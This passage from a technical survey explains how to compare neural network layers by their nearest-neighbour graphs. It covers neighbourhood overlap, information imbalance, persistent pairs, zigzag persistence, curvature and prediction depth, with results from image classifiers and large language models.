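A curve comparing each layer with the input shows how many of the original neighbours remain. For photographs, these neighbours are images with similar pixels, often because they are similarly light or dark. In ResNet-152, hardly any of them remain by layer 34. A probe might still detect brightness there, but brightness no longer determines which photographs are closest.

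The input is a poor reference for a language model if each text is represented by its last token. Before the first block, all texts that end in a full stop have the same vector, apart from any position information the model adds. Thousands of texts may then be tied for nearest neighbour, and the software breaks the ties arbitrarily. The output of the first block is a safer reference, as is an average over each text's tokens.

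Comparing each layer with the output shows when the final arrangement of neighbours appears. In ResNet-152, the overlap with the output stays close to zero until layer 142, then reaches 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152. Early layers with low overlap may still be useful. Doimo and colleagues found that the network separates animals from man-made objects well before layer 142. This separation hardly affects the overlap because most of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbours at the output belong to its own class, such as a particular breed of dog.

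Measuring overlap with the output also requires choosing what counts as the output. In ResNet-152, the last hidden layer shares only 73% of its neighbours with the class scores computed from it, so a curve measured against the hidden layer will differ from one measured against the scores.

Jiang and colleagues use Jaccard similarity to compare adjacent layers, but a different measure to compare each layer with the final one. In both layers, they remove all edges longer than a chosen percentile of that layer's edge lengths, which splits the neighbour graph into separate groups of samples. They then compute the mutual information between the two groupings, which measures how much a sample's group at one layer reveals about its group at the other, and add up the results over percentiles from 5 to 95. This captures similarities in larger groups that short neighbour lists miss, but the scores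 have no fixed maximum, which makes them harder to compare between models.

### The full matrix and the values for single samples

All three curves come from one matrix, which holds the overlap of every layer with every other. The comparisons with the next layer lie just beside the diagonal, those with the input fill the first row, and those with the output fill the last column. These entries do not determine the rest. If layers 1 and 2 overlap by a, and layers 2 and 3 by b, then layers 1 and 3 overlap by at least a + b − 1 and at most 1 − |a − b|. With a = b = 0.5, that overlap could be anything from 0 to 1.

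A matrix comparing every pair of layers can show when neighbours leave and come back. Suppose layers 1 and 5 share 70% of their neighbours, but each shares only 40% with layer 3. The matrix shows that most of the change at layer 3 was temporary, perhaps because a few very large coordinates dominated the distances there. A plot of adjacent layers would show low overlap around layer 3 and make the change look permanent. The matrix also shows blocks of consecutive layers with similar neighbours, as Hryniowski and Wong found in LeNet-5.

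Computing the matrix from the neighbour lists takes far less computation than finding the neighbours. A network with 48 blocks has 1,128 pairs of layers, so a dataset of 90,000 samples requires comparing about 100 million pairs of short lists.

Each entry in the matrix is an average over samples. A histogram of the values for single samples shows how much they differ. Doimo and colleagues plotted one for label agreement, the fraction of a sample's neighbours that share its label. At layer 151, many photographs had values near 0 and many others near 1, so the average described few of them well. The individual values are also more informative than the average in the six-sample example. C has an overlap of 0 and the other five samples have 0.5, which correctly identifies C as the sample that moved.

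Overlap is a coarse measure for a single sample because, with k = 10, it can only be a multiple of 0.1. In a dataset of 1,024 samples, about 9% would share at least one neighbour between the two layers by chance. Checking several values of k, or the neighbours themselves, is therefore safer than relying on a difference of 0.1 for one sample.

### Measures that use ranks

Overlap doesn't measure how far a lost neighbour has moved. If a neighbour ranks 10th at one layer and 11th at the next, it drops out of a list with k = 10, just as it would if it had become the most distant point in the dataset. Trustworthiness, a measure from data visualisation, and information imbalance both avoid this by using ranks. Information imbalance can also differ depending on which of the two layers comes first.

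Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced information imbalance to compare any two ways of measuring distance on the same data. To compute it from layer l to layer m, find each sample's nearest neighbour at layer l and look up that neighbour's rank at layer m. Then average the ranks and divide by N/2, which is the average rank expected by chance:

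Δ(l → m) = (2/N²) Σᵢ rᵐ(i, jᵢ)

Here jᵢ is the nearest neighbour of sample i at layer l, and rᵐ(i, jᵢ) is its rank by distance from i at layer m. Δ is 2/N, practically 0 for a large dataset, if every nearest neighbour at layer l is also the nearest at layer m, and about 1 if the layers are unrelated. Low values therefore mean high similarity, whereas with overlap high values do.

In the six-sample example, the nearest neighbours at layer 1 have ranks of 1, 1, 4, 2, 2 and 1 at layer 2. They add up to 11, so Δ(1 → 2) = 2 × 11/36 = 0.61. In the other direction, the ranks are 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 1, so Δ(2 → 1) = 0.67. With six samples the lowest possible value is 0.33, so both results are about halfway between identical nearest neighbours and chance. Overlap, by comparison, was practically at chance. The ranks reflect, for example, that D and E are still close even though C has moved between them.

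The two directions differ more if layer m discards information. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, give the example of a parabola, y = x². Two samples with similar x always have similar y, but samples at x = −0.8 and x = 0.8 have the same y and are far apart in x. If many samples are spread evenly between x = −1 and x = 1, Δ(x → y) is close to 0 and Δ(y → x) is about 0.67. Overlap is about 0.5 in both directions, because roughly half of a sample's neighbours in y come from the opposite side of the parabola, so it can't be used to tell that x predicts y better than y predicts x.

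Glielmo and colleagues distinguish four cases, which they illustrate with data from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

| Δ(l → m) | Δ(m → l) | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The layers have equivalent neighbours | l uses x, y and z; m uses x and y; z hardly varies |
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The layers are unrelated | l uses x; m uses y |
| Low | High | l predicts m, but m does not predict l | l uses x, y and z; m uses only x |
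| Medium | Medium | Each layer has something the other lacks | l uses x, y and z; m uses y, z and w |

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied the measure to five language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They computed it from each layer to the first and last layers, much like the input and output curves for overlap. They also counted how many consecutive later layers each layer could predict with an imbalance of at most 0.1, which is less sensitive to small steps between layers than a comparison with the next layer alone. They tried neighbourhood overlap too but could not interpret the results. Because they represented each text by its last token, it is unclear whether another form of pooling would have made the overlap results easier to interpret.

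Acevedo and colleagues measured information imbalance in DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and in the smaller Llama-3-8B. When both models processed English sentences, neighbours at late layers predicted neighbours at early layers much better than the reverse. Information imbalance measures only what the nearest neighbour reveals, not everything that one could calculate from the activations. Late layers can therefore be better predictors even though the network computes them from early layers and cannot add information about the input. Two sentences can be close at an early layer because they use similar words, then move apart as later layers incorporate more of the context. Acevedo and colleagues conjecture that the last layers combine information about meaning with information about specific words, which the model needs to predict the next token. They tested only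 these two models.

They also compared English sentences with their Italian translations at each layer of DeepSeek-V3. Similarity was greatest in the central layers, whether measured by overlap, CKA or information imbalance. Overlap peaked at only about 0.1 for the last token and 0.4 for an average over 20 tokens, which the researchers attribute to neighbours that narrowly miss being counted. As a check, they shuffled the translations in a similar comparison of English and Spanish, and the information imbalance rose to about 1 at every layer.

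Information imbalance also has a limitation, because a few very large ranks can dominate the average. A value of 0.10 can arise if 90% of samples keep their nearest neighbour and the nearest neighbours of the other 10% move to random ranks, or if every nearest neighbour falls to about rank 4,500 in a dataset of 90,000. With k = 30, the overlap might be around 0.9 in the first case and close to 0 in the second. A histogram of the ranks distinguishes the two cases.

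The two measures also complement each other because they are most sensitive at different degrees of similarity. Acevedo and colleagues generated data with 100 coordinates and compared them with versions that kept only some of these. Information imbalance was more sensitive when the versions had few coordinates in common, and overlap was more sensitive when they had many. Overlap should therefore suit adjacent layers, which usually share most of their neighbours, while information imbalance should be more useful for layers that are far apart.

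Computing information imbalance takes more than the saved neighbour lists, because a sample's nearest neighbour at one layer may rank far beyond k at the other. Finding that rank requires counting how many samples are closer than the neighbour at the other layer, which takes another full pass over the distances. Using a random subset of a few thousand samples reduces the work, as long as the ranks are still computed over the whole dataset. *DADApy* (2022) describes a Python package of the same name that implements both overlap and information imbalance.

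## Following pairs and groups of samples from layer to layer

One has to follow individual pairs of samples from layer to layer to see whether they stay neighbours throughout the network. Even a high average overlap between two distant layers doesn't show this, because pairs that are neighbours in both layers may have separated in between.

### Persistent pairs

Hryniowski and Wong count two samples as a pair at a layer if either is in the other's neighbour list. They call a pair α-persistent between two layers if it is never missing for more than α layers in a row between them. With α = 0, the pair must be present at every layer.

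For example, two samples might be neighbours at layers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, but not at layer 3. With α = 0 they have two runs, from layer 1 to 2 and from layer 4 to 6, while with α = 1 they have a single run from layer 1 to 6. Allowing a short gap makes sense because neighbours near the end of a list often drop out only briefly.

A birth-and-death table summarises all the runs, with a row for each layer where a run can start and a column for each layer where it can end. A gap longer than α splits the layers at which a pair is present into separate runs. Each run adds 1 to the matching cell, so a pair that returns after such a gap counts twice.

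In the six-sample example, where C leaves A and B and moves in among D, E and F, the table looks like this:

| | Last present at layer 1 | Last present at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First present at layer 1 | 3 (A–C, B–C, D–F) | 3 (A–B, D–E, E–F) |
| First present at layer 2 | | 5 (A–D, B–D, C–D, C–E, C–F) |

Three pairs remain, three disappear and five are new, so the total rises from six to eight. The total can change even though each sample's neighbour list has a fixed length, because the number of pairs depends on how many neighbours are mutual. Two of the new pairs, A–D and B–D, and one of the lost pairs, D–F, involve only samples that never moved.

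### Handwritten digits in LeNet-5

Hryniowski and Wong applied both overlap and persistence to LeNet-5 and the MNIST handwritten digits. They first computed the average Jaccard similarity between each pair of their 12 measurement points, for k = 15, 100, 6,000 and 12,000.

Similarity rose gradually for all pairs of operations as k increased from 15 to 6,000. It then fell between 6,000 and 12,000, most noticeably among the last few operations, even though the Jaccard similarity expected by chance rises from about 0.05 to 0.11 over that range. The proposed explanation is that MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit. Near the output, a list of 6,000 neighbours consists mostly of images of the same digit, and further operations hardly change which ones. A list of 12,000 has to include images of other digits for half its members, and those members can change more easily.

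At all four values of k, the matrices showed blocks that matched the usual division into layers, each made up of a convolution, a ReLU and sometimes a pooling step. Operations within a layer had more similar neighbours than operations in different layers.

The birth-and-death table uses k = 15 and α = 0. The input graph has about 666,000 pairs, of which 455,000 (68%) vanish at the first convolution and 28,700 (4.3%) last to the output. Adding up the table's cells also gives the number of pairs that enter each later operation and the share that vanish there.

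| Operation | Pairs before it | Pairs that vanish | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 666,000 | 455,000 | 68% |
| ReLU | 652,000 | 549,000 | 84% |
| Pooling | 668,000 | 560,000 | 84% |
| Second convolution | 653,000 | 508,000 | 78% |
| ReLU | 661,000 | 133,000 | 20% |
| Pooling | 655,000 | 207,000 | 32% |
| Third convolution | 661,000 | 603,000 | 91% |
| ReLU | 632,000 | 538,000 | 85% |
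| Matrix multiplication | 667,000 | 331,000 | 50% |
| ReLU | 666,000 | 291,000 | 44% |
| Output multiplication | 652,000 | 180,000 | 28% |

The counts only partly fit the block pattern. The second convolution, its ReLU and its pooling step form a block, but the ReLU and pooling after the first convolution each remove 84% of the pairs, more than the step into the next layer does.

The 28,700 pairs that last throughout are far more than chance would produce, since two unrelated graphs of this size would share only about 240. Hryniowski and Wong think these pairs are probably true neighbours on the surface that underlies the data. Some may be near-duplicates.

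The early operations create many pairs that last for only one operation. Hryniowski and Wong suggest that these operations put the images roughly where they need to be for classification, and that the rest of the network fine-tunes their positions. This could be true even though 95% of the pairs at the output date from the third convolution's ReLU or later. An image might reach the region of its own digit early and keep changing neighbours within it, since there are 6,000 candidates for 15 places. We can't tell from the table whether this happens, because it has no labels.

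At the third convolution, which they label C2 because they count from zero, 91% of the incoming pairs vanish. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that C2 and its ReLU mostly add persistent pairs and let most other pairs through, which would make both good candidates for removal. They do note one large loss: 286,000 pairs appear at the second convolution and vanish at the third, as if C2 were undoing the earlier change.

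Pairs that vanish and return might explain the discrepancy. In the Jaccard matrices, the matrix multiplication after C2 is almost as similar to the pooling step before C2 as it is to the ReLU after it; the two similarities differ by only about 0.05. If that holds at k = 15, roughly 300,000 pairs are present both before C2 and after the matrix multiplication, but only about 43,000 of them are present at every step in between. The others would have been missing for one or two operations, and a table with α = 2 would count them as persistent.

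Hryniowski and Wong looked only at α = 0 in one small network, and did not test whether LeNet-5 still works without C2. Their table is most useful as a demonstration of the method.

### From pairs to groups

A group of samples can stay together even if the pairs within it change. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, follow groups with zigzag persistence, a method from topological data analysis, which describes a dataset by features such as separate pieces and holes. It works as follows:

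1. Build a k-nearest-neighbour graph at each layer.
2. Fill in every triangle whose three edges are present, every tetrahedron whose six edges are present, and so on up to a chosen dimension. These filled shapes are called simplices, and together they form a simplicial complex.
3. Between each layer and the next, insert their intersection, which contains only the points, edges and filled shapes that both layers have.
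4. Find the components (separate pieces), the loops that no filled triangles cover, and the higher-dimensional holes at each layer and each intersection.
5. Match these features along the whole sequence and record where each one appears (its birth) and disappears (its death).

Two layers may have quite different edges, so they are linked through their intersection, which contains only what exists in both. The links point alternately back to the earlier layer and forward to the later one, hence the name "zigzag".

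In the six-sample example, layer 1 has two components, ABC and DEF. The only edges in the intersection are A–B, D–E and E–F, so its three components are AB, C and DEF. Layer 2 has one component containing all six samples. The method records one component that lasts throughout, one that ends when the groups merge at layer 2, and one that exists only in the intersection. There are no loops, because filled triangles cover every closed path.

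Four samples at the corners of a square form a loop when k = 2, because each is linked to the two adjacent corners and the four edges enclose a hole. If the next layer squashes the square until two opposite corners are neighbours, a new edge joins them and divides the square into two triangles. The method fills both triangles, so the loop disappears.

In a small example, Gardinazzi and colleagues gave the language model Mistral 7B a set of 12 prompts asking which month comes four months after a given one, and built graphs with k = 2. The activation vectors of the 12 month names formed a prominent loop between layers 5 and 14. At the last word of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer, a loop appeared later, at layer 21, and lasted until layer 32.

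A component can lose samples and gain others until none of the original ones remain, and still count as the same component as long as it stays separate from the rest. Zigzag persistence can therefore show that a group survived 20 layers, but finding out which samples stayed in it requires going back to the pairs.

### Four phases in language models

Gardinazzi and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have 32 layers. They represented each text by its last token. For most of their results, they used 16 sets of 500 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews.

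They concentrated on loops, which were much more common than other features. They measured the share of all loops that are born at each layer, and also inter-layer persistence, the fraction of loops at one layer that also exist at another layer and everywhere in between, much like α = 0 for pairs. They averaged this fraction over all the other layers, weighting either nearby layers more heavily, to emphasise short-lived loops, or distant ones, to emphasise long-lived loops.

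| Phase | Loops | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Many appear and soon vanish | The model rearranges the texts rapidly |
| Middle layers | New loops are the most likely to last | Relative positions become stable |
| Middle to late layers | Few short-lived loops appear, and many older ones remain | The model makes small adjustments |
| Last two or three layers | Births rise sharply and persistence drops | The model rearranges the texts again to produce its output |

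The third phase is the easiest to locate. When the researchers give nearby layers more weight, persistence reaches a plateau, which they define as the layers where it is within 10% of its maximum. On a mixed collection of texts, the plateau covered layers 20–27 in Llama 2, 20–28 in Llama 3, 20–29 in Mistral and 19–29 in Pythia. The researchers also used the plateau to choose which layers to prune. The four models' curves differed more in height than in shape. For long-lived loops, Pythia had the highest peak and Mistral the lowest.

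The general pattern also appeared in three larger Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and with other kinds of text. Computer code was a partial exception, since most programming languages had fewer short-lived loops in the middle layers. The results stayed within a standard deviation when the number of texts changed from 100 to 1,000.

Shuffling the words within each prompt lowered persistence in the second half of the network but hardly changed the births of short-lived loops. The rapid rearrangement in the early layers therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the text makes sense.

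The choice of k is less well tested. Gardinazzi and colleagues computed results for k from 1 to 15, then chose k = 4 because it gave the most holes. From about k = 6, the whole graph tends to form a single component, so components provide no information. As a check, they took the Llama 3 graph at each layer and deleted its shortest edges until it had 400 to 600 components. The persistence curves for both loops and components then resembled the original curve for loops. This shows that the pattern survives the loss of many short edges, but not that it holds for other values of k.

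It is also best not to read too much into individual loops. With 500 texts and k = 4, the graph has at least 1,000 edges. Connecting 500 points takes only 499, and each extra edge closes another loop, so there are at least 501 loops before any triangles are filled in. Many of the loops that remain after that may be gaps between sparse samples. They can still show when the neighbours change, but unlike the ring of months, most probably have no meaning of their own.

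With 10,000 texts, k = 10 and simplices of up to ten dimensions, the computation took about two hours on a server processor.

### Counting holes at each layer

Earlier work counted components and holes (the Betti numbers) separately at each layer, without matching them between layers. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, measured these counts in small networks trained to separate two classes. They defined the distance between two samples as the number of edges on the shortest path between them in the neighbour graph. This makes layers comparable even if the samples are far more spread out in one layer than in another.

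Their simulated datasets had known shapes, one of which was nine discs inside a larger disc with nine holes. They chose values of k and the linking distance that gave the correct counts for the input, then used the same values at every layer. Across more than 10,000 experiments, the Betti numbers fell as the data passed through the network. They fell fastest with ReLU and most slowly with tanh, a smooth function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

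For real data the correct counts are unknown, so Naitzat and colleagues tried several linking distances. The table shows the total number of components, loops and cavities for images of the digit 0 in ten-layer networks trained to tell them from other digits.

| Function | Samples linked if within | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 edge | 525 | 199 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
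| ReLU | 2 edges | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3 edges | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 1 edge | 525 | 408 | 266 | 156 | 9 |
| tanh | 2 edges | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| tanh | 3 edges | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The ReLU network reduces 525 features to one by layer 6 when the linking distance is one edge, but at three edges there is nothing to simplify to begin with. The drop is therefore a finding about one scale, and a single curve of Betti numbers would be misleading.

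The measured Betti numbers fall with tanh, even though in exact arithmetic tanh can't join separate pieces or close a hole, because it never maps two different points to the same place. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the drop to rounding. Uneven stretching could also be responsible, since it changes the neighbour lists even when the underlying surface stays in one piece. A drop in the measured Betti numbers is therefore weak evidence that a layer has changed the surface's topology.

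*Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022) measures how much layers of image classifiers differ by comparing how long holes persist in each layer as the linking distance grows. It also examines how each layer organises related classes, using mapper graphs in which each node is a cluster of samples and an edge joins clusters that share samples.

### Measuring curvature

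Curvature describes how the neighbourhoods of two linked samples relate to each other. It tends to be positive on edges within tightly knit groups and negative on edges that bridge separate groups. Ricci flow, a process from geometry, shrinks positively curved regions and stretches negatively curved ones. Since a classifier also pulls each class together and pushes classes apart, some researchers have asked whether its layers act like steps of a Ricci flow.

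Baptista, Barp and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning as Ricci Flow*, used a simple definition, Forman curvature. For an edge between samples i and j it is

F(i, j) = 4 − deg(i) − deg(j),

where deg(i) is the number of edges at i. In the six-sample example, the edge D–E has a curvature of 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 at layer 1 and 4 − 4 − 3 = −3 at layer 2, although neither D nor E has moved.

A network's Ricci coefficient is the correlation, across layers, between the total curvature of all edges at a layer and the change in the total distance between samples, counted in edges, from that layer to the next. A negative value means that distances grow more after layers with low curvature, as they would under Ricci flow.

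They trained 1,512 small classifiers and could compute the coefficient for 1,227 accurate ones. It was negative in 93% of these, but they had chosen k for each type of network and dataset to make the coefficient as negative as possible. The best k ranged from 0.6% to 25% of the test set. Classifiers with a more negative coefficient were slightly more accurate (p = 0.023), but this is weak evidence because k could vary so freely.

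Hehl and colleagues later found that, on four synthetic datasets, the coefficient was negative in 89–99% of networks even without training. They attribute this to how the coefficient is defined. A graph with many hubs has very negative total curvature and also short paths, so its distances tend to grow at the next layer whatever the network has learned.

They proposed a local version with a different measure, Ollivier curvature:

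O(i, j) = 1 − W(i, j) / d(i, j)

Here d is the number of edges on the shortest path between i and j, and W is the average distance that the neighbours of i would have to travel along the graph to take the places of the neighbours of j. The curvature is positive if the two neighbourhoods are closer together than i and j themselves. For each sample, they correlated the average curvature of its edges at each layer with the average change in its distance to its neighbours between that layer and the next.

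In untrained networks, the local coefficient averaged between −0.04 and 0.04. In networks trained on pairs of classes from three image datasets, it averaged between −0.27 and −0.76, depending on the dataset and network size, and 73–98% of samples had negative values. Two measures of curvature that take less computation gave consistent results. These results are much better evidence that training produces the pattern, at least in fully connected networks 15 to 50 neurons wide and 7 to 15 layers deep.

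In the preprint, Hehl and colleagues also proposed using the coefficient to decide when to stop training and how many layers to use. In the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, they say only that their results suggest connections with training time and depth.

A few samples can still distort this kind of measure. Hehl and colleagues also computed the curvature gap, which compares edges within a class with edges between classes and should grow as the classes separate. On 1,000 test images of the digits 1 and 7, the gap collapsed in the later layers. After they removed the five images that the network had misclassified, it grew steadily from layer to layer. Those five images accounted for almost all the remaining edges between the classes. They sat among images of the wrong digit, so their edges to those images looked like ordinary edges within a class.

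## Comparing neighbours with labels and single predictions

If the samples have labels, such as cat and dog, one can check how often neighbours at each layer share a label. Unlike overlap, this compares every layer with a fixed reference, so one layer can match the labels better than another.

### Label agreement

A layer's label agreement is the average fraction of a sample's k neighbours that share its label. Doimo and colleagues compute it with the overlap formula, replacing one of the two adjacency matrices with a matrix whose entry for samples i and j is 1 if they share a label and 0 otherwise. In ResNet-152, label agreement rises from 0.10 to 0.72 near the output.

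If the labels were shuffled, a sample in a class of n members, in a dataset of N samples, would have an expected label agreement of (n − 1)/(N − 1), which is roughly the class's share of the data. If 90% of a set of medical scans show healthy patients, the chance level is about 0.9 for healthy scans and 0.1 for the rest, and the average over all scans is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A layer with a label agreement of 0.82 may therefore not separate the two groups at all, so unbalanced datasets need a separate value for each class.

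Agreement also can't reach 1 in small classes. If a class has n members and n ≤ k, a sample's maximum agreement is (n − 1)/k. Valeriani and colleagues' smallest protein superfamilies have ten members, so their maximum is 0.9 with k = 10 and 0.18 with k = 50.

In the six-sample example with k = 2, suppose A and B are cats and the other four are dogs.

| Sample | Class | Agreement at layer 1 | Agreement at layer 2 | Chance level | Ceiling |
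|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | Cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | Dog | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D, E, F | Dog | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

C starts among the cats and moves to the other dogs, which raises the average label agreement from 0.67 to 0.83, the highest value possible. Overlap was close to chance here, partly because one dog replaced another in the neighbour lists of A and B. Replacing one dog with another doesn't change label agreement.

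### Letting the neighbours vote

One can also classify a sample at each layer by majority vote, giving it the most common label among its neighbours there. Both of C's neighbours are cats at layer 1 and dogs at layer 2, so C is classified as a cat at layer 1 and a dog at layer 2. A and B have one neighbour of each class at both layers, so their votes are tied. To classify a new sample, one finds its nearest neighbours among the training samples, whose labels are known.

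A vote can be right even when label agreement is low. If 12 of a photograph's 30 neighbours share its label and the other 18 are spread evenly over nine classes, agreement is only 0.4, but the photograph's label still wins, with 12 votes to 2 for each other class. With two classes, an agreement of 0.4 always means the vote is wrong.

Researchers have used these votes to warn that a prediction may be wrong, to identify the layer at which a sample's class becomes visible, and to explain why a network gave a particular answer. A warning is useful if it is right often enough, even if nobody knows why it works. An explanation is harder to justify because it requires evidence that the network would have answered differently without the supposed reason.

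### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, used the votes to estimate how early a network reaches its final prediction. They took a vote among the 30 nearest training images at the input, after selected layers and after the final softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote, through to the softmax, matches the network's final prediction. The depth is 0 if the votes match from the input onward.

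For example, suppose a network classifies an image as a cat.

| Layer | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Dog | Cat | Dog | Cat | Cat | Cat |

The prediction depth is 3, because the vote at layer 2 still differs from the final answer. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) describes prediction depth more loosely as the earliest layer that predicts the label, which would give a depth of 1. The stricter definition uses the network's prediction rather than the true label, so wrong predictions have a depth too.

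A linear probe would be a poor substitute for the vote. In VGG16, logistic regression could already separate all CIFAR-10 training images by class after the first convolution, so almost every training image would have a depth close to 0. The vote's position within a layer also matters. Baldock and colleagues found that votes were more accurate just before a ReLU than just after it, and took them before the ReLU in VGG16 and the fully connected network.

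They trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers on four image datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Fashion MNIST (clothes) and SVHN (house numbers). For each combination of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each time leaving out a random 10% of the training images. Each image was therefore left out about 25 times, so they could average its depth separately over the networks that had trained on it and those that had not. Averaging helps because depth has few possible values. VGG16 has only 15, so a single network gives thousands of images the same depth.

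The average depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the same order in which most people would rank them from easiest to hardest. Depths were similar across training runs and architectures, especially between the two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16.

### Accuracy, confidence and learning speed

Networks were more often right about images with a low prediction depth. Nearly all the networks that had not trained on such an image also made the same prediction for it, while at high depths the prediction often depended on the training run. The depth in one ResNet18 also predicted how consistent the predictions of 24 others would be, so depth in a single network can be used as a rough sign that a prediction is unstable.

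Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Some images had a low prediction depth even though almost all networks misclassified them in the same way, so prediction depth doesn't reveal such shared mistakes.

Baldock and colleagues measured confidence by the output margin, the difference between the two highest class scores. In 25 VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between a test image's average depth and the logarithm of its output margin was −0.70. It was −0.69 for the input margin, an estimate of the smallest change to the image that would alter the prediction. Images with a lower depth therefore tended to have more confident predictions that took larger changes to the image to alter.

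They then changed the training method to produce smaller output margins, using 4,096 images of horses and deer. The average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the training images formed clear class groups only in the last layers. But accuracy also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the late grouping may come from poor learning in general rather than from the small margins.

Networks also learned low-depth images earlier in training. For each image, Baldock and colleagues recorded the training step after which the network's prediction stopped changing. This step came later for images with a higher depth in all four datasets.

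### Mislabelled and ambiguous images

The votes can separate an image's appearance from the label the network has learnt for it. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained VGG16 on them. The neighbours of many mislabelled images voted for the original class in the earlier layers and for the random label in the last layers. During training, the network likewise first classified these images by their original class and later learnt the random labels.

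Comparing an image's two average depths distinguishes four kinds of image. Baldock and colleagues illustrated them with CIFAR-10 photographs of birds.

| Depth when left out of training | Depth when included | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue sky, which look like aeroplanes |
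| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Mislabelled images belong in the second row. If a truck were labelled as a bird, a network that hadn't trained on the image would classify it as a truck, while a network that had would need many layers to group it with birds. But a correctly labelled bird in flight produces the same pattern. Removing every image with this pattern would also remove unusual but correctly labelled examples, so it is better to use the depths to choose which images a person should check. Baldock and colleagues similarly warn that removing ambiguous images could leave rare subgroups out of the training data.

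For the third kind, a vote at a middle layer can be more accurate than the full network. On the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fitted the description, the full ResNet18 was 25% accurate, while the vote at layer 4 was 98% accurate. The selection exaggerates this gain because it favours images on which the early vote is right and the full network is wrong. A low depth in training means the early votes match the correct label, and a high depth outside training means the final answer differs from the votes at many earlier layers. The selection also requires the true label, so one can't use it to decide which new images to classify at layer 4.

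Baldock and colleagues trained small networks without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). ResNet18 reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100. The researchers expected the same patterns in larger models and in tasks other than image classification, but did not test this.

### Later tests of prediction depth

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) extended the idea to language models, using a tuned lens instead of neighbours. A tuned lens is a small trained component that turns an intermediate layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The prediction depth is then the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. It correlated positively with learning time on every task tested, as it did in the image classifiers.

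That correlation may not be specific to prediction depth. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared ten difficulty scores on CIFAR-10, including loss, learning time and how often an image goes from correctly to incorrectly classified during training, but not prediction depth. After averaging over training runs, the rank correlations between the scores were all above 0.6, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. A new score is therefore likely to correlate with learning time even if it adds little information to existing scores.

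Kwok and colleagues also found that the rank of a single image is unreliable. When they averaged scores over five training runs and repeated this with five other runs, the median change in rank was 3–10% of the dataset, depending on the score (1,500 to 5,000 places among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images). Hard images varied most from run to run, and a search for label errors depends on those images. Baldock and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training 250 networks, but few people can do that with a large model.

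Baldock and colleagues concluded that early layers generalise and later layers memorise, because mislabelled images get their wrong label only in the last layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) challenged this conclusion in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* by changing the layers themselves. They trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on image datasets in which 10% of the labels were wrong, then reset one layer or block at a time to an earlier stage of training. Resetting the final layers had little effect on the predictions for mislabelled images.

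In another experiment with ResNet-9, they reset a layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, keeping the rest of the network fixed. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the retrained layer had not been trained on those images. The information needed to produce the wrong labels must therefore have been in the other layers. If the wrong labels had disappeared, this would not have proved that the layer stored them, because retraining might have reached a different solution.

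By contrast, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* reports that Stephenson and colleagues had reversed memorisation earlier, in 2021, by resetting the final layers of image classifiers. The layers that matter may differ between networks, as they did between the three architectures that Maini and colleagues tested. A high prediction depth shows where the neighbours start to agree with a wrong label, but the information that produces this agreement can come from much earlier layers.

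The same caution applies to shortcuts, features that happen to occur with a class in the training data, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the prediction depths of shortcuts and genuine features, assuming that a network favours a shortcut if its average depth is clearly lower. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer is responsible for shortcut learning. Earlier blocks mostly help encode the shortcut, while later ones lose the genuine feature. A low prediction depth may therefore help detect a shortcut, but it doesn't identify a layer that one could retrain to remove it.

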